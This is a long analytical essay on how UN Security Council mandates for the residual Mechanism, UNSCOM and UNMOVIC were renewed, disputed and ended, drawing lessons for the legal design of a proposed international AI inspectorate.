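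The nine signatories had just enough votes to pass a resolution, but Russia could veto it. Three of the nine could likewise veto any resolution Russia proposed. Since each side could block the other, the 2010 wording and the UN officials who had to apply it decided the outcome. No court had ruled on who was right. The Secretary-General treated the Mechanism as still in existence, so its judges kept their posts.

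Still, the founders of an AI inspectorate would do better to copy resolution 1244, under which the Kosovo mission continues if the Council does nothing. The Mechanism continues "following" a review, which let its opponents dispute whether that condition had been met and gave them a fixed date every two years to do so. The Mechanism's clause also leaves the prosecutor's position vulnerable, since the Council appoints the prosecutor and has to vote each time the term ends.

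The Council can schedule a review of a body without making the body's survival depend on it. Reviews are useful because a body that nobody has to look at again can become expensive and idle. The nine signatories themselves want the Council to decide within the year on cutting costs, closing the Mechanism's two large facilities and moving its archives.

### Would the permanent members agree to this?

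Governments can foresee the reverse veto. If Washington knows that Beijing could keep inspectors in American data centres indefinitely, it has good reason to refuse an open-ended mandate at the start, and Beijing has the same reason. On this view, the reverse veto is of little use to an AI inspectorate, because no government with something to lose would grant it.

The Council's practice since the 1990s mostly supports the objection. As the Iraq sanctions dragged on, France, Russia and China grew frustrated that they could not end or loosen them without American and British consent. In May 2000 the Council imposed an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea for only 12 months. Later that year it limited a ban on diamonds from Sierra Leone to 18 months and new measures against the Taliban to 12 months.

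The Council continued to impose open-ended duties on states. Resolution 1373 and the 2006 sanctions on North Korea have no end date. The Council has been much more careful about giving open-ended mandates to the people who check compliance. The mandate of the experts monitoring the North Korean sanctions had to be renewed every year, and it lapsed after Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024.

Fixed terms are still normal. In June 2026 the Council extended its sanctions on the Democratic Republic of the Congo to 1 July 2027 and the mandate of the experts who monitor them to 1 August 2027, according to UN Press' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2825 (2026), Security Council Extends Sanctions Regime* (2026). UN News' *Security Council extends critical stabilisation force in Syria* (2026) reports that in the same month the Council renewed the mandate of the Golan Heights observer force, which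 dates from 1974, for another six months.

A UN body with a fixed term can last for decades if the Security Council keeps renewing it. UN peacekeepers arrived in Cyprus in 1964, and the Council recently extended their mandate to 31 January 2027 by 13 votes to none, according to UN Press' *Security Council Renews Mandate of United Nations Peacekeeping Force in Cyprus* (2026). They have stayed for more than sixty years because no permanent member has wanted them gone badly enough to veto an extension. Inspectors whose job includes finding fault with American and Chinese companies could not count on the United States and China to hold back their vetoes.

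The exceptions arose in particular circumstances. The Council wrote the Kosovo clause in a hurry to end a war. Less than four months earlier, China had vetoed an extension for UN peacekeepers in neighbouring Macedonia, which probably made Western governments keen to avoid annual votes. The residual Mechanism was easier to accept because the Council expected it to shrink as its prisoners, witnesses and cases dwindled, whereas an AI inspectorate would more likely grow.

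The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the most useful exception, because the permanent members knew exactly what they were agreeing to. Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions but let a party to the deal bring them back by reporting serious non-compliance. The sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China agreed to give up their power to block new sanctions for ten years, after which the resolution would end.

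Even that date did not prevent a dispute. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, but Russia and China maintain that the step was invalid and that all the resolution's provisions lapsed on 18 October 2025. Iran's UN ambassador repeated the argument in June 2026, objecting that the Secretary-General had no mandate to issue another report on the resolution, according to Mehr News' *Iran objects UN report on Res. 2231 as SC mandate expired* (2026). The Secretariat had continued its work despite the objections, as it had with the Mechanism.

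The objection is right about what the permanent members usually do, and it is probably right about AI. They have accepted a reverse veto over a monitoring body or a set of sanctions when they badly needed a deal, or when they could see where the arrangement would end. Neither condition currently holds for an AI inspectorate. A serious incident could make them badly need a deal, at least for a few weeks, and the founders would have to get the clause into the resolution before the pressure eased.

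### The same choice in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the choice between a fixed term and an open-ended mandate matters less there. If all 193 members voted on an ordinary resolution, 97 votes would be enough to extend a renewable mandate or end an open-ended one. No government, however powerful, could end the body or preserve it on its own.

The UN Human Rights Council, a 47-member body that the Assembly created, works on the same principle. In October 2026 it voted 28 to 10, with 9 abstentions, to extend its fact-finding mission for Sudan by a year, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). China voted against the extension, and in the Security Council its veto would have ended the mission.

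The default matters again if the Assembly treats the body as a matter of peace and security, because such decisions require two thirds of the votes cast. With all 193 states voting, a decision to renew a fixed-term body or to end an open-ended one would need 129 votes, so 65 states could block it. If the Assembly split as it did over the Russian AI draft in November, the 57 states on the losing side could block either decision.

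States could dispute which majority applies, and the Assembly can decide by simple majority that a new category of questions requires two thirds. States could also challenge the body's funding whenever the Assembly voted on the UN budget, which always requires a two-thirds majority. An Assembly inspectorate with an open-ended mandate could therefore continue to exist legally with the support of a minority but still lose its funding.

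## Why did the first Iraq inspection commission collapse?

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began inspecting Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes in 1991 under an open-ended mandate, so no permanent member could abolish it alone. It still collapsed when Iraq refused to let its inspectors in after December 1998. UNSCOM was dormant for its last year, until the Security Council replaced it in December 1999.

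### A ceasefire with inspectors attached

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* set the terms of the ceasefire on 3 April 1991, and Iraq accepted them three days later. Paragraph 8 required Iraq to give up, under international supervision, its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres.

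Paragraph 9(b) gave the Secretary-General 45 days to write a plan for a special commission that would inspect Iraq and take possession of the weapons. The plan had to provide for both within 45 days of the Council's approval, so the handover was due in about three months. The resolution gave the commission no expiry date. Many Council members and inspectors expected the work to take perhaps a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

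The Council gave the nuclear inspections to the Director General of the IAEA, who ran them through an Iraq Action Team outside the agency's usual inspection department. Only UNSCOM could add undeclared sites to the team's list. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, explains in an essay for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI that the IAEA's governing bodies were unsuited to coercive inspections, and that the Council wanted its own subsidiary organ to make the sensitive decision to enter undeclared sites. The Action Team soon found uranium enrichment work that the IAEA's regular inspectors had missed.

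Paragraph 22 linked the inspections to Iraq's income. The embargo on Iraqi exports, most importantly oil, would end on "Council agreement that Iraq has completed all actions" required of it on weapons. Any permanent member could veto that agreement and keep the embargo in place. The required actions also included a promise never to acquire the weapons again, and the drafters did not explain when that promise would count as completed.

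In May 1991 Iraq agreed in an exchange of letters that inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy records, interview people and take samples. The Council then added three resolutions:

- Resolution 707, in August 1991, demanded "full, final and complete" disclosure of Iraq's weapons programmes.
- Resolution 715, in October 1991, approved plans for long-term monitoring of sites that could produce weapons again. The UN Security Council asked for reports at least every six months but set no end date. Iraq called the plans unlawful and accepted them only in November 1993.
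- Resolution 1051, in March 1996, required Iraq and its suppliers to report shipments of goods with both civilian and military uses, so that inspectors could check where the goods went. It bound every exporting country.

### What UNSCOM achieved

By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had sent more than 250 inspection missions to Iraq, according to a United Nations summary of its work. UNSCOM (1998) reported in March that it had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for making more. In 1996 it also oversaw the demolition of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory. Iraq had denied having any biological weapons programme until 1995, when inspectors confronted it with evidence that it had bought huge quantities of the material used to grow bacteria.

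Those figures count what UNSCOM destroyed and don't show how much remained. *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta, 2003), a survey published just after the American-led invasion, found that UNSCOM could give only partial reassurance about many of the weapons Iraq claimed to have used up or destroyed itself.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country without an Iraqi government to obstruct it. According to Ekéus's SIPRI essay, the group concluded that by 1997 UNSCOM and the Action Team had found and eliminated everything the Council had prohibited. Ekéus is hardly a neutral witness, and his summary leaves out how much Iraq had secretly destroyed in 1991. But he is right on the main point, that the stockpiles the American and British governments cited as grounds for the war did not exist.

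Monitoring also seems to have worked. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) reports that Iraq worked on banned missiles in 1992 and 1993, stopped once the monitoring system was running, and started again only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNSCOM had therefore done most of its job before it lost access.

### Disputes over access

Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the first month. A United Nations chronology records that in June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. In September a nuclear team spent four days in a car park because Iraq would not let it leave with documents it had found. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry for about three weeks. When they got in, they saw signs that someone had removed material in the meantime.

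In those years, pressure from the Council usually got the inspectors in. When Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft in January 1993, the Council called this a "material breach" of resolution 687, hinting at a return to force. American, British and French aircraft then bombed targets in southern Iraq, and Iraq let the flights resume.

The disputes became harder to settle after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq handed over a large collection of documents, which it said he had hidden on a chicken farm, and admitted concealing weapons work. Inspectors then tried to find out who had organised the concealment, which led them to the Special Republican Guard and the intelligence services, on which Saddam Hussein relied for his safety.

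In March 1996 Iraq made inspectors wait up to 17 hours to enter five sites. In June it turned a team away the day after the Council demanded immediate access. In autumn 1997 it declared "presidential sites" off limits. Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special procedures for eight of these sites in February 1998, and the Council threatened the "severest consequences" if Iraq broke the agreement.

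### No agreed point of completion

Iraq had made its disarmament nearly impossible to prove. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed weapons it should have handed over, and admitted this only in March 1992. The hidden stock included more than 24,000 chemical munitions and about 90 missiles (89 according to the UN chronology, 92 according to UNMOVIC). Iraq said it had no records of the destruction. It also moved and planted pieces of destroyed weapons at some of the sites, according to UNSCOM findings published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

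UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance, which the Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes as matching everything Iraq had bought or made against everything it had used or destroyed.

Scott Ritter, an American former UNSCOM inspector, thought this standard had become a trap. *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter, 2000) gives the example of artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Iraq declared 13,500, and UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 12,747. Iraq said bombing in the 1991 war had destroyed the other 753, but inspectors found four intact shells at a bombed storage site. The mustard inside was still 94 to 97 per cent pure, so UNSCOM made finding the rest a priority. Ritter pointed out that a serious attack would take thousands of shells. He wanted the Council to ask whether Iraq still had a usable capability, and he believed it did not by 1997.

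The inspectors had good reason to insist on evidence. Iraq submitted five "full, final and complete" disclosures of its biological programme, and in September 1997 an international panel unanimously judged the fifth incomplete. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) reports that Iraq first described its work on the nerve agent VX as laboratory research, then declared in 1996 that it had produced 3.9 tonnes. But inspectors could not obtain records that Iraq had burned or never kept. UNMOVIC concluded that asking a country to prove it has no weapons left is "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

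The Council never adopted a list of what Iraq still had to do. In June 1998, seven years after the ceasefire, UNSCOM's second chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, gave Council members an informal paper on the issues he needed to settle before he could report that Iraq had met the conditions of paragraph 22. The United Nations record describes the paper as "for information". Butler and Iraq agreed on a six-week schedule for some of the issues. On 5 August, soon after the schedule ended, Iraq suspended cooperation and demanded an end to the embargo and a reorganisation of UNSCOM.

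### The split over sanctions

Even if Iraq had met every disarmament requirement, the embargo might not have ended, because the United States had tied the sanctions to Saddam Hussein's hold on power as early as 1991. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, publicly rejected the view that Iraq's compliance on weapons would be enough to lift them. Iraq seems to have concluded that the sanctions would stay however much it cooperated.

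China, France and Russia moved in the opposite direction. The Arms Control Association, an American organisation that publishes research on weapons policy, attributes this to the constant confrontations, reports of suffering among Iraqi civilians and the trade these countries were losing. Although they could not overcome an American veto, they could stop helping to enforce UNSCOM's demands.

In June 1997 the Council unanimously condemned Iraq for refusing access. On 23 October it voted ten to none to threaten Iraqi officials with travel restrictions, but China, France, Russia, Egypt and Kenya abstained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003). Six days later Iraq announced it would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American staff and told them to leave.

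This move briefly reunited the Council, which imposed the travel restrictions unanimously in November. It condemned Iraq unanimously again in September and November 1998. The members still agreed that Iraq was breaking the rules, but they disagreed about what to do. The Washington Institute noted that the Council had not found Iraq in "material breach" since 1993, and called the Council's responses "progressively more timid".

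One measure the members could agree on probably made matters worse. The September 1998 resolution halted the Council's regular reviews of the sanctions until Iraq cooperated again, as UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records. Iraq already doubted that cooperation would bring relief, and now it had no scheduled review at which the Council might grant it.

### Borrowed staff and American intelligence

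UNSCOM received no share of the regular UN budget. The Secretary-General proposed charging all member states, but some objected, and the Council decided that Iraq should pay. Iraq refused for five years to sell oil on the UN's terms, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. In October 1996 Ekéus warned that he would have to start closing UNSCOM down in January. Iraq began selling oil under UN supervision that December, and UNSCOM and the IAEA received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds.

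UNSCOM's cash costs were only about $25–30 million a year because governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice that. In 1998 they supplied more than 40 of the 60 or so staff at its New York office. The UN had few weapons experts of its own, so without this help UNSCOM could hardly have begun inspections within two months. But UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes difficult to show that the borrowed staff answered only to the commission. UNSCOM also relied on national laboratories to test its samples, sometimes with no second laboratory to check the result, and it did not give Iraq a share of them.

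Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and it was partly right. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi government communications. ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts* dates an American admission about surveillance by the inspectors to 8 January. UNSCOM wanted the intercepts because they could reveal where Iraq was hiding things, but they also helped the United States, which wanted Saddam Hussein gone. In March, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden its own listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission.

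### Withdrawal and the year without access

The inspectors had left before those reports appeared. Iraq had stopped all inspections on 31 October 1998 and let them resume in mid-November under threat of air strikes. On 15 December Butler reported to the Council that Iraq was still not cooperating. He withdrew his staff the next day, and within hours the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq. Ritter objects that they used Butler's report to justify the bombing before the Council could discuss it, and without the Council's authorisation. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return.

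In March 1999 a panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim advised the Council to get inspectors back into Iraq as soon as possible. In its report, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, the panel warned that UN inspectors could no longer give any assurance about Iraq's weapons and that their earlier knowledge was losing its value. The panel thought a stronger monitoring system was feasible under the existing resolutions, but that no system would work unless Iraq accepted it.

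Butler's term ended on 30 June, and nobody succeeded him. His American deputy, Charles Duelfer, was left in charge of a commission that could not inspect anything.

On 17 December 1999, the Council voted 11 to 0 to adopt resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Its inspectors would be UN employees, partly to keep national intelligence agents out, according to the Arms Control Association. Malaysia abstained, as did China, France and Russia. Any of those last three could have vetoed the resolution, but a veto would have left UNSCOM in place.

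### The four tests, year by year

UNSCOM passed the first test, legal existence, from its founding in spring 1991 until 17 December 1999. Its results on the other three tests varied considerably.

| Year | Access | Money and staff | Reliance on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Wide, after standoffs | Governments lend staff and equipment | Strong: the Council threatens force when Iraq detains a team |
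| 1992 | Wide, with one long refusal | Frozen Iraqi assets help pay | Strong: the Council confirms that UNSCOM decides what Iraq must destroy |
| 1993 | Blocked in January, then restored | Chairman reports a cash problem | Strong: "material breach", followed by air raids |
| 1994 | Good; Iraq threatens to end it in October | Still short of cash | Strong: unanimous demand for cooperation |
| 1995 | Good; Iraq sets another deadline, then drops it | Frozen assets no longer cover costs | Strong: Iraq admits the biological programme that inspectors had suspected |
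| 1996 | Delays and refusals | Near closure until oil money arrives | Unanimous support, but Iraq defies it |
| 1997 | Refusals; Iraq expels American staff | Secure funding, borrowed staff | Divided: five members abstain in October |
| 1998 | Partial, then none from 16 December | Secure funding, borrowed staff | Divided: two members bomb Iraq, citing a report the Council has not discussed |
| 1999 | None | Funded, but no chairman after June | No new findings to rely on |

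UNSCOM survived its worst shortage of money. The Security Council divided over how to enforce inspections in 1997, more than a year before the inspectors lost access for good. The commission was legally dissolved only after that.

### Which explanation fits best?

Iraqi obstruction was the immediate cause of UNSCOM's collapse. But Iraq obstructed inspectors as boldly in 1991 as in 1998, and between those years the inspectors still destroyed a large part of its arsenal. Obstruction explains why the inspectors needed the Security Council's backing, but not why that backing stopped working.

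The Council's loss of unity fits the timing better. In January 1993 France joined the bombing and Iraq backed down. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed without France or the Council's authorisation, and Iraq ended the inspections for good. The comparison isn't perfect, because in 1993 Iraq had also been sending people across the demilitarised border with Kuwait. Still, the inspectors reached a similar view, and UNMOVIC puts cohesion among the permanent members first in its list of key lessons.

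UNSCOM's loss of independence is a less convincing cause of its collapse. The commission depended on borrowed staff from the beginning, including in its most successful years, and the most damaging disclosures came after the inspectors had left. Those disclosures help explain why the Council set up a new commission instead of sending UNSCOM back.

The lack of a fixed goal probably divided the Council more than anything else. Iraq repeatedly tied its cooperation to progress on lifting the embargo, setting deadlines in October 1994 and August 1995. A clear standard for completion could have kept France, Russia and China supporting the inspectors for longer, because they could have told Iraq exactly what it still had to do and what it would get in return. It would not have made Iraq honest, since Iraq was already lying about biological weapons in April 1991, two weeks after the Council adopted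 the ceasefire terms.

UNMOVIC also advises against mandates that are "open-ended, vague or with loose language". This criticism concerns the wording of Iraq's obligations and the inspectors' powers, and is not an argument for an expiry date. If UNSCOM had needed yearly renewal, Russia or China might well have vetoed the renewal after the October 1997 vote, and the inspectors could have lost access a year earlier than they did.

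## How did the second Iraq commission survive four years with an unsettled mandate?

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 and closed in February 2008. It inspected Iraq for less than four months of that time. After the American-led invasion of March 2003, the Security Council twice promised to revisit UNMOVIC's mandate but did not do so until June 2007. UNMOVIC is the closest UN example of an inspectorate whose founders never settled its future. It survived because only a new resolution could end it and Council members could not agree on the terms. Meanwhile, Iraqi oil money covered its costs.

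### What the Council changed in 1999

Resolution 1284 gave UNMOVIC the same broad rights of entry as UNSCOM, again with no expiry date. It also made the inspectors UN employees and set up a College of Commissioners, 16 experts who advised the chairman on policy and on his reports to the Council. The Council turned down Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, to lead UNMOVIC and in January 2000 approved Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA.

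In the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, the verification specialist Trevor Findlay describes how Blix tried to avoid UNSCOM's troubles with intelligence agencies. Blix pledged that information would flow only from governments to the inspectors. UNMOVIC also took over most of the training from member states and taught its recruits about Iraqi history and culture.

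Iraq still had to pay all of UNMOVIC's costs. The commission received 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue, as UNSCOM had, according to Scoop's *At Iraq's Request, Security Council Transfers Funds To Nuclear Watchdog Agency*.

The drafters also tried to set a test for when the work was complete, which UNSCOM had lacked. Once the inspectors had started work in Iraq, UNMOVIC and the IAEA would each have 60 days to list the main disarmament tasks that remained. The Council would approve the lists, and the requirements on Iraq for each task had to be "clearly defined and precise".

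Iraq's reward was less certain. If it cooperated fully for 120 days, the Council intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time. The Council would have to renew each suspension, so the United States or Britain could bring the sanctions back by vetoing a renewal.

The unsettled mandate was one reason China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained on Resolution 1284 (United Nations, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)*, 1999). France called the criteria for lifting sanctions ambiguous. China asked why Iraq would comply if it could see no end to the sanctions, and wanted their suspension to be automatic. Russia said that letting the resolution pass did not oblige it to support the use of force to carry it out. Iraq rejected the resolution outright, and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, predicted that the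 three permanent members' abstentions would be the resolution's "political Achilles heel".

For almost three years UNMOVIC could not enter Iraq. Its staff studied UNSCOM's files, chose sites to visit and trained inspectors.

### 111 days of inspections

Iraq agreed in September 2002 to let inspectors return, under the threat of an American invasion. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and strengthened the inspectors' powers. The first inspectors reached Baghdad in less than three weeks and began work on 27 November.

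UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no UN inspector had visited before. The IAEA's Iraq Nuclear Verification Office, the successor to its Action Team, carried out another 237 at 148 sites. Iraq did not keep UNMOVIC out of any site, but it delayed surveillance flights and made it hard to interview scientists without government minders. Blix counted at least 100 questions that Iraq had not answered.

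The inspectors found no sign that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. They did find a few empty chemical warheads, as well as Al Samoud 2 missiles that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres. They had destroyed two thirds of these missiles by the time they left. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, later said that with more Iraqi cooperation the agency could have given the Council a thorough assessment within a few months.

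The UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March, and the invasion began on 20 March. On 19 March, UNMOVIC gave the Council its list of remaining disarmament tasks, the completion criterion the Council had asked for in 1999, but there were no inspectors left in Iraq to apply it.

### Two promises to revisit the mandate

On 22 May 2003 the Council adopted resolution 1483, which dealt mainly with the occupation of Iraq. The Council also reaffirmed Iraq's disarmament obligations and stated its "intention" to revisit the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA. It restated that intention in resolution 1546, on 8 June 2004, when it endorsed the return of sovereignty to an Iraqi government. The Council set no date for the review in either resolution and did not say what would happen if it never held one. UNMOVIC therefore legally kept every power the Council had given it in 1999.

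UNMOVIC could not use them, because the United States and Britain controlled Iraq and had their own search under way. They had set up the Iraq Survey Group with Australia, giving it a team of about 1,400 people. The United States and Britain had also told the Council in a letter of 8 May 2003 that they would handle Iraq's disarmament themselves. Russia wanted resolution 1546 to mention a return of UN inspectors. RFE/RL (2004) reported that American and interim Iraqi leaders replied that it was premature to decide UNMOVIC's status while the Survey Group was still working. UNMOVIC's spokesman said the Survey Group had had no formal contact with his organisation.

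The official reason lost its force once the Survey Group had finished. Its September 2004 report, presented by Charles Duelfer and usually called the Duelfer report, found no stockpiles. The United States then argued that UNMOVIC should close. It also had an obvious interest in keeping UN inspectors from checking the case it had made for war. Security was a real obstacle too. In August 2003 a truck bomb killed 22 people at the Canal Hotel, the UN's Baghdad headquarters, where UNMOVIC had its offices.

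The IAEA could not carry out its Security Council mandate in these years, but it still entered Iraq using the safeguards agreement that Iraq had signed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every year from 2003 to 2006, it checked the nuclear material left at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site. Those visits covered much less than the Council had authorised.

### What the staff did without access

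By early 2005 UNMOVIC had 51 weapons experts and other professionals from 25 countries at its New York headquarters, according to its *Twentieth quarterly report* (2005). Nine Iraqi employees looked after its offices and laboratories in Baghdad, and four people in Cyprus maintained equipment in case inspections resumed.

Some of the work in New York was useful. Analysts examined satellite images of 353 of the 411 sites that inspectors had visited before the war, and found that looters or demolition crews had stripped or razed about 90 of them. Many of those sites had held equipment with both civilian and military uses. UNMOVIC asked all of Iraq's neighbours whether any of it had crossed their borders, and eventually traced some to Jordan and the Netherlands.

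The staff also studied how terrorists might make small quantities of chemical or biological agents, commented on the Duelfer report, and wrote a history of Iraq's weapons programmes that ran to more than 1,000 pages. They held 39 training courses over the commission's lifetime to keep a roster of about 380 inspectors ready for work. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the satellite analysts did worthwhile work unrelated to Iraq, making maps for other UN agencies.

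UNMOVIC could not have completed its mandate by desk work alone. In 1991 Iraq declared that it had imported 103 vials of bacteria and used 13 of them. It handed over the other 90 unopened, but a single opened vial can produce a hundred more, and those can produce further stocks. UNSCOM had concluded that tracing all such stocks was virtually impossible. UNMOVIC agreed, and thought the best answer was to monitor Iraq for signs of new production, which it was not being allowed to do.

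Security Council Report's *UNMOVIC* (2006) put the commission's cost at about $1 million a month, and Kulish's *UN Weapons Inspection Team for Iraq, UNMOVIC* (2007) put it at $10 million a year by the end. At those rates, four years cost between $40 million and $50 million, which the UN took from an account holding the proceeds of earlier Iraqi oil sales. This arrangement protected UNMOVIC well because no government had to include the commission in its own budget and the General Assembly did not have to vote on its funding. The only state losing money was Iraq, which wanted the funds for reconstruction but had no vote on the Council.

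### Why nobody closed it

The United States and Britain had wanted to end the mandate since shortly after the invasion, and Iraq asked the Council to end it in March 2005, November 2006 and April 2007. Russia could have vetoed a resolution ending the mandate but never had to, because the United States and Britain waited to call a vote until they were confident that it would pass.

Russia wanted UNMOVIC and the IAEA to assess what had happened to Iraq's weapons, using the Survey Group's evidence. The United States would not share its intelligence and saw no need for a final report by UNMOVIC. Because the United States could have vetoed any new instructions to the inspectors and Russia could have vetoed their dismissal, the old mandate stayed as it was.

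The Council struggled to agree on how to close UNMOVIC because Iraq's disarmament obligations were still in force, and ending the inspections could imply that Iraq had met them. The United States and Britain wanted the resolution to cite the Duelfer report as evidence. Russia objected that the Council could not rely on a report by a country so deeply involved in Iraq, especially when UNMOVIC had not seen the documents behind it. Both sides were probably also thinking of the war, since an official UN finding that Iraq had no banned weapons in March 2003 would have suited Moscow, which had opposed the invasion, and embarrassed Washington.

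Several members also wanted to wait for an elected Iraqi government that could make its own commitments. In March 2005 Brazil's ambassador, then president of the Council, said such a government would give the Council a partner to consult, RFE/RL reported. Iraq did not have a permanent government until May 2006.

The archives were another problem because they contained instructions for making nerve agents and biological weapons, along with the names of companies and countries that had supplied Iraq. Security Council Report noted that some members might not want records of their own part in that trade to go to the UN archives.

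Closing UNMOVIC took four years partly because keeping a small office in New York was easier for the Council than arguing over whether to close it. In March 2006 UNMOVIC's acting chairman, Demetrius Perricos, told reporters that Council members increasingly agreed it was time "to wrap things up". Three months later Security Council Report still expected no decision. It observed that members did not want to reopen the arguments about the war, and that the Council had never thought the matter important enough for sustained attention. The possibility of a Russian veto also made closure harder.

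Perricos may have contributed to the delay. He took the job in July 2003, initially for six months, and stayed for four years. He regularly asked the Council in public to revisit the mandate. In a 2007 diplomatic cable, *Security Council Votes to Terminate Unmovic*, the US Mission to the UN complained that he "actively lobbied" to keep UNMOVIC open and find a future role for its staff. The mission wanted UNMOVIC closed, so it was not neutral, but an official who believed in the inspectors' expertise had good reason to try to save the organisation.

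### Resolution 1762

In spring 2007 the United States and Britain began drafting a resolution to end the mandates. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Yakovenko, objected that an early draft broke the Council's own rules. The Arms Control Association's *Security Council May Close Iraq Inspection Unit* reports that he wanted the American search teams' findings to go officially to the UN. But by June a Russian official said that Russia did not oppose closure so long as the Council followed proper procedures.

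The compromise was to have Perricos and an IAEA representative brief the Council in person. The American cable describes the briefings as a response to a Russian request and a way to close UNMOVIC without a written final report.

On 29 June 2007, his last day at work, Perricos told the Council that the Survey Group's main finding matched UNMOVIC's own. He then listed what nobody could account for:

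- 25 Al Samoud 2 missiles and 326 engines from another type of missile.
- More than 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and military uses.
- The contents of bunkers at Muthanna, once Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, which intruders had broken into since UN inspectors saw them sealed in 1994.

A few more interviews, samples and documents would have settled some of these questions, he said, but others would have stayed open whatever the inspectors did. The Council therefore had to decide whether it could accept a "residue of uncertainty". In 1991 it had expected to address any remaining doubts through a further period of monitoring, of unspecified length.

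The Council adopted resolution 1762 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. In the text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007), the Council avoided certifying that Iraq had disarmed. It called the inspectors' work "no longer necessary" to verify compliance and left Iraq's obligations in place. As evidence, it attached a letter in which the American and British foreign ministers said they had taken all appropriate steps to deal with Iraq's known weapons, and one in which Iraq's foreign minister asked for closure. The Council invited Iraq to report on its progress within a year.

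Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that UNMOVIC had never certified that the file could be closed, and that the Council still had no clear answer about what weapons Iraq had possessed in March 2003. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *The situation concerning Iraq* (2007), shows that South Africa also would have preferred closure based on a UN report and that Indonesia wanted a technical assessment first, though both voted in favour. France thought the little uncertainty that remained no longer justified such an exceptional monitoring regime.

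Russia could have used the reverse veto to keep UNMOVIC going indefinitely. But that would only have preserved an office that could not inspect anything, against the wishes of an elected Iraqi government. A permanent member has less reason to defend a body that has become dormant.

### Winding up

Fourteen employees stayed on after the vote to sort the archives, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC*. In August 2007 they found chemicals that UN inspectors had apparently brought back from Iraq in 1996 and left in a UN office in New York. The discovery caused a brief alarm, but Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007) found that the danger was smaller than first feared.

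UNMOVIC closed on 29 February 2008, eight months after its mandate ended. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* describes what happened to its records and money. The Council sealed confidential records for 30 years and strictly confidential ones for 60, and a committee of three UN officials was to consider requests for earlier access. The UN kept $12 million to pay for the closure, and the unspent money went to Iraq through its development fund.

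The roster of inspectors fared worst, because resolution 1762 noted its existence and encouraged governments to maintain similar expertise but gave nobody the job of keeping the roster up. In June 2008 the Secretary-General was still suggesting that the UN find a practical way to preserve what the inspectors had learned. The Council did not replace the monitoring either. Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009, which brought in inspectors from the OPCW, but no international body inspects missiles or biological weapons.

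### Proposals for a permanent inspectorate

France, Russia, Canada, Japan and the European Union had shown interest in using UNMOVIC's staff and equipment for a permanent body. Blix argued that the Council needed a team it could send anywhere at short notice, particularly to look for biological weapons and missiles. He later chaired the independent Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, which in June 2006 recommended a small technical unit under the Council that could organise inspections from a roster of trained experts. Richard Weitz, an American security analyst, also proposed a small standing cell.

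Findlay wanted to transfer all of UNMOVIC's capabilities to the new body. It would investigate suspected weapons programmes for the Council or the Secretary-General and, when invited, visit countries that wanted to show they were complying. Between missions it would brief the Council, which he thought would particularly help elected members, since many of them have no weapons experts of their own. He saw the body as a complement to the IAEA and the OPCW, not a competitor.

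The United States preferred to wind UNMOVIC down. According to Security Council Report, some permanent members resisted the EU's version of the plan, and by mid-2006 the Council had stopped discussing it.

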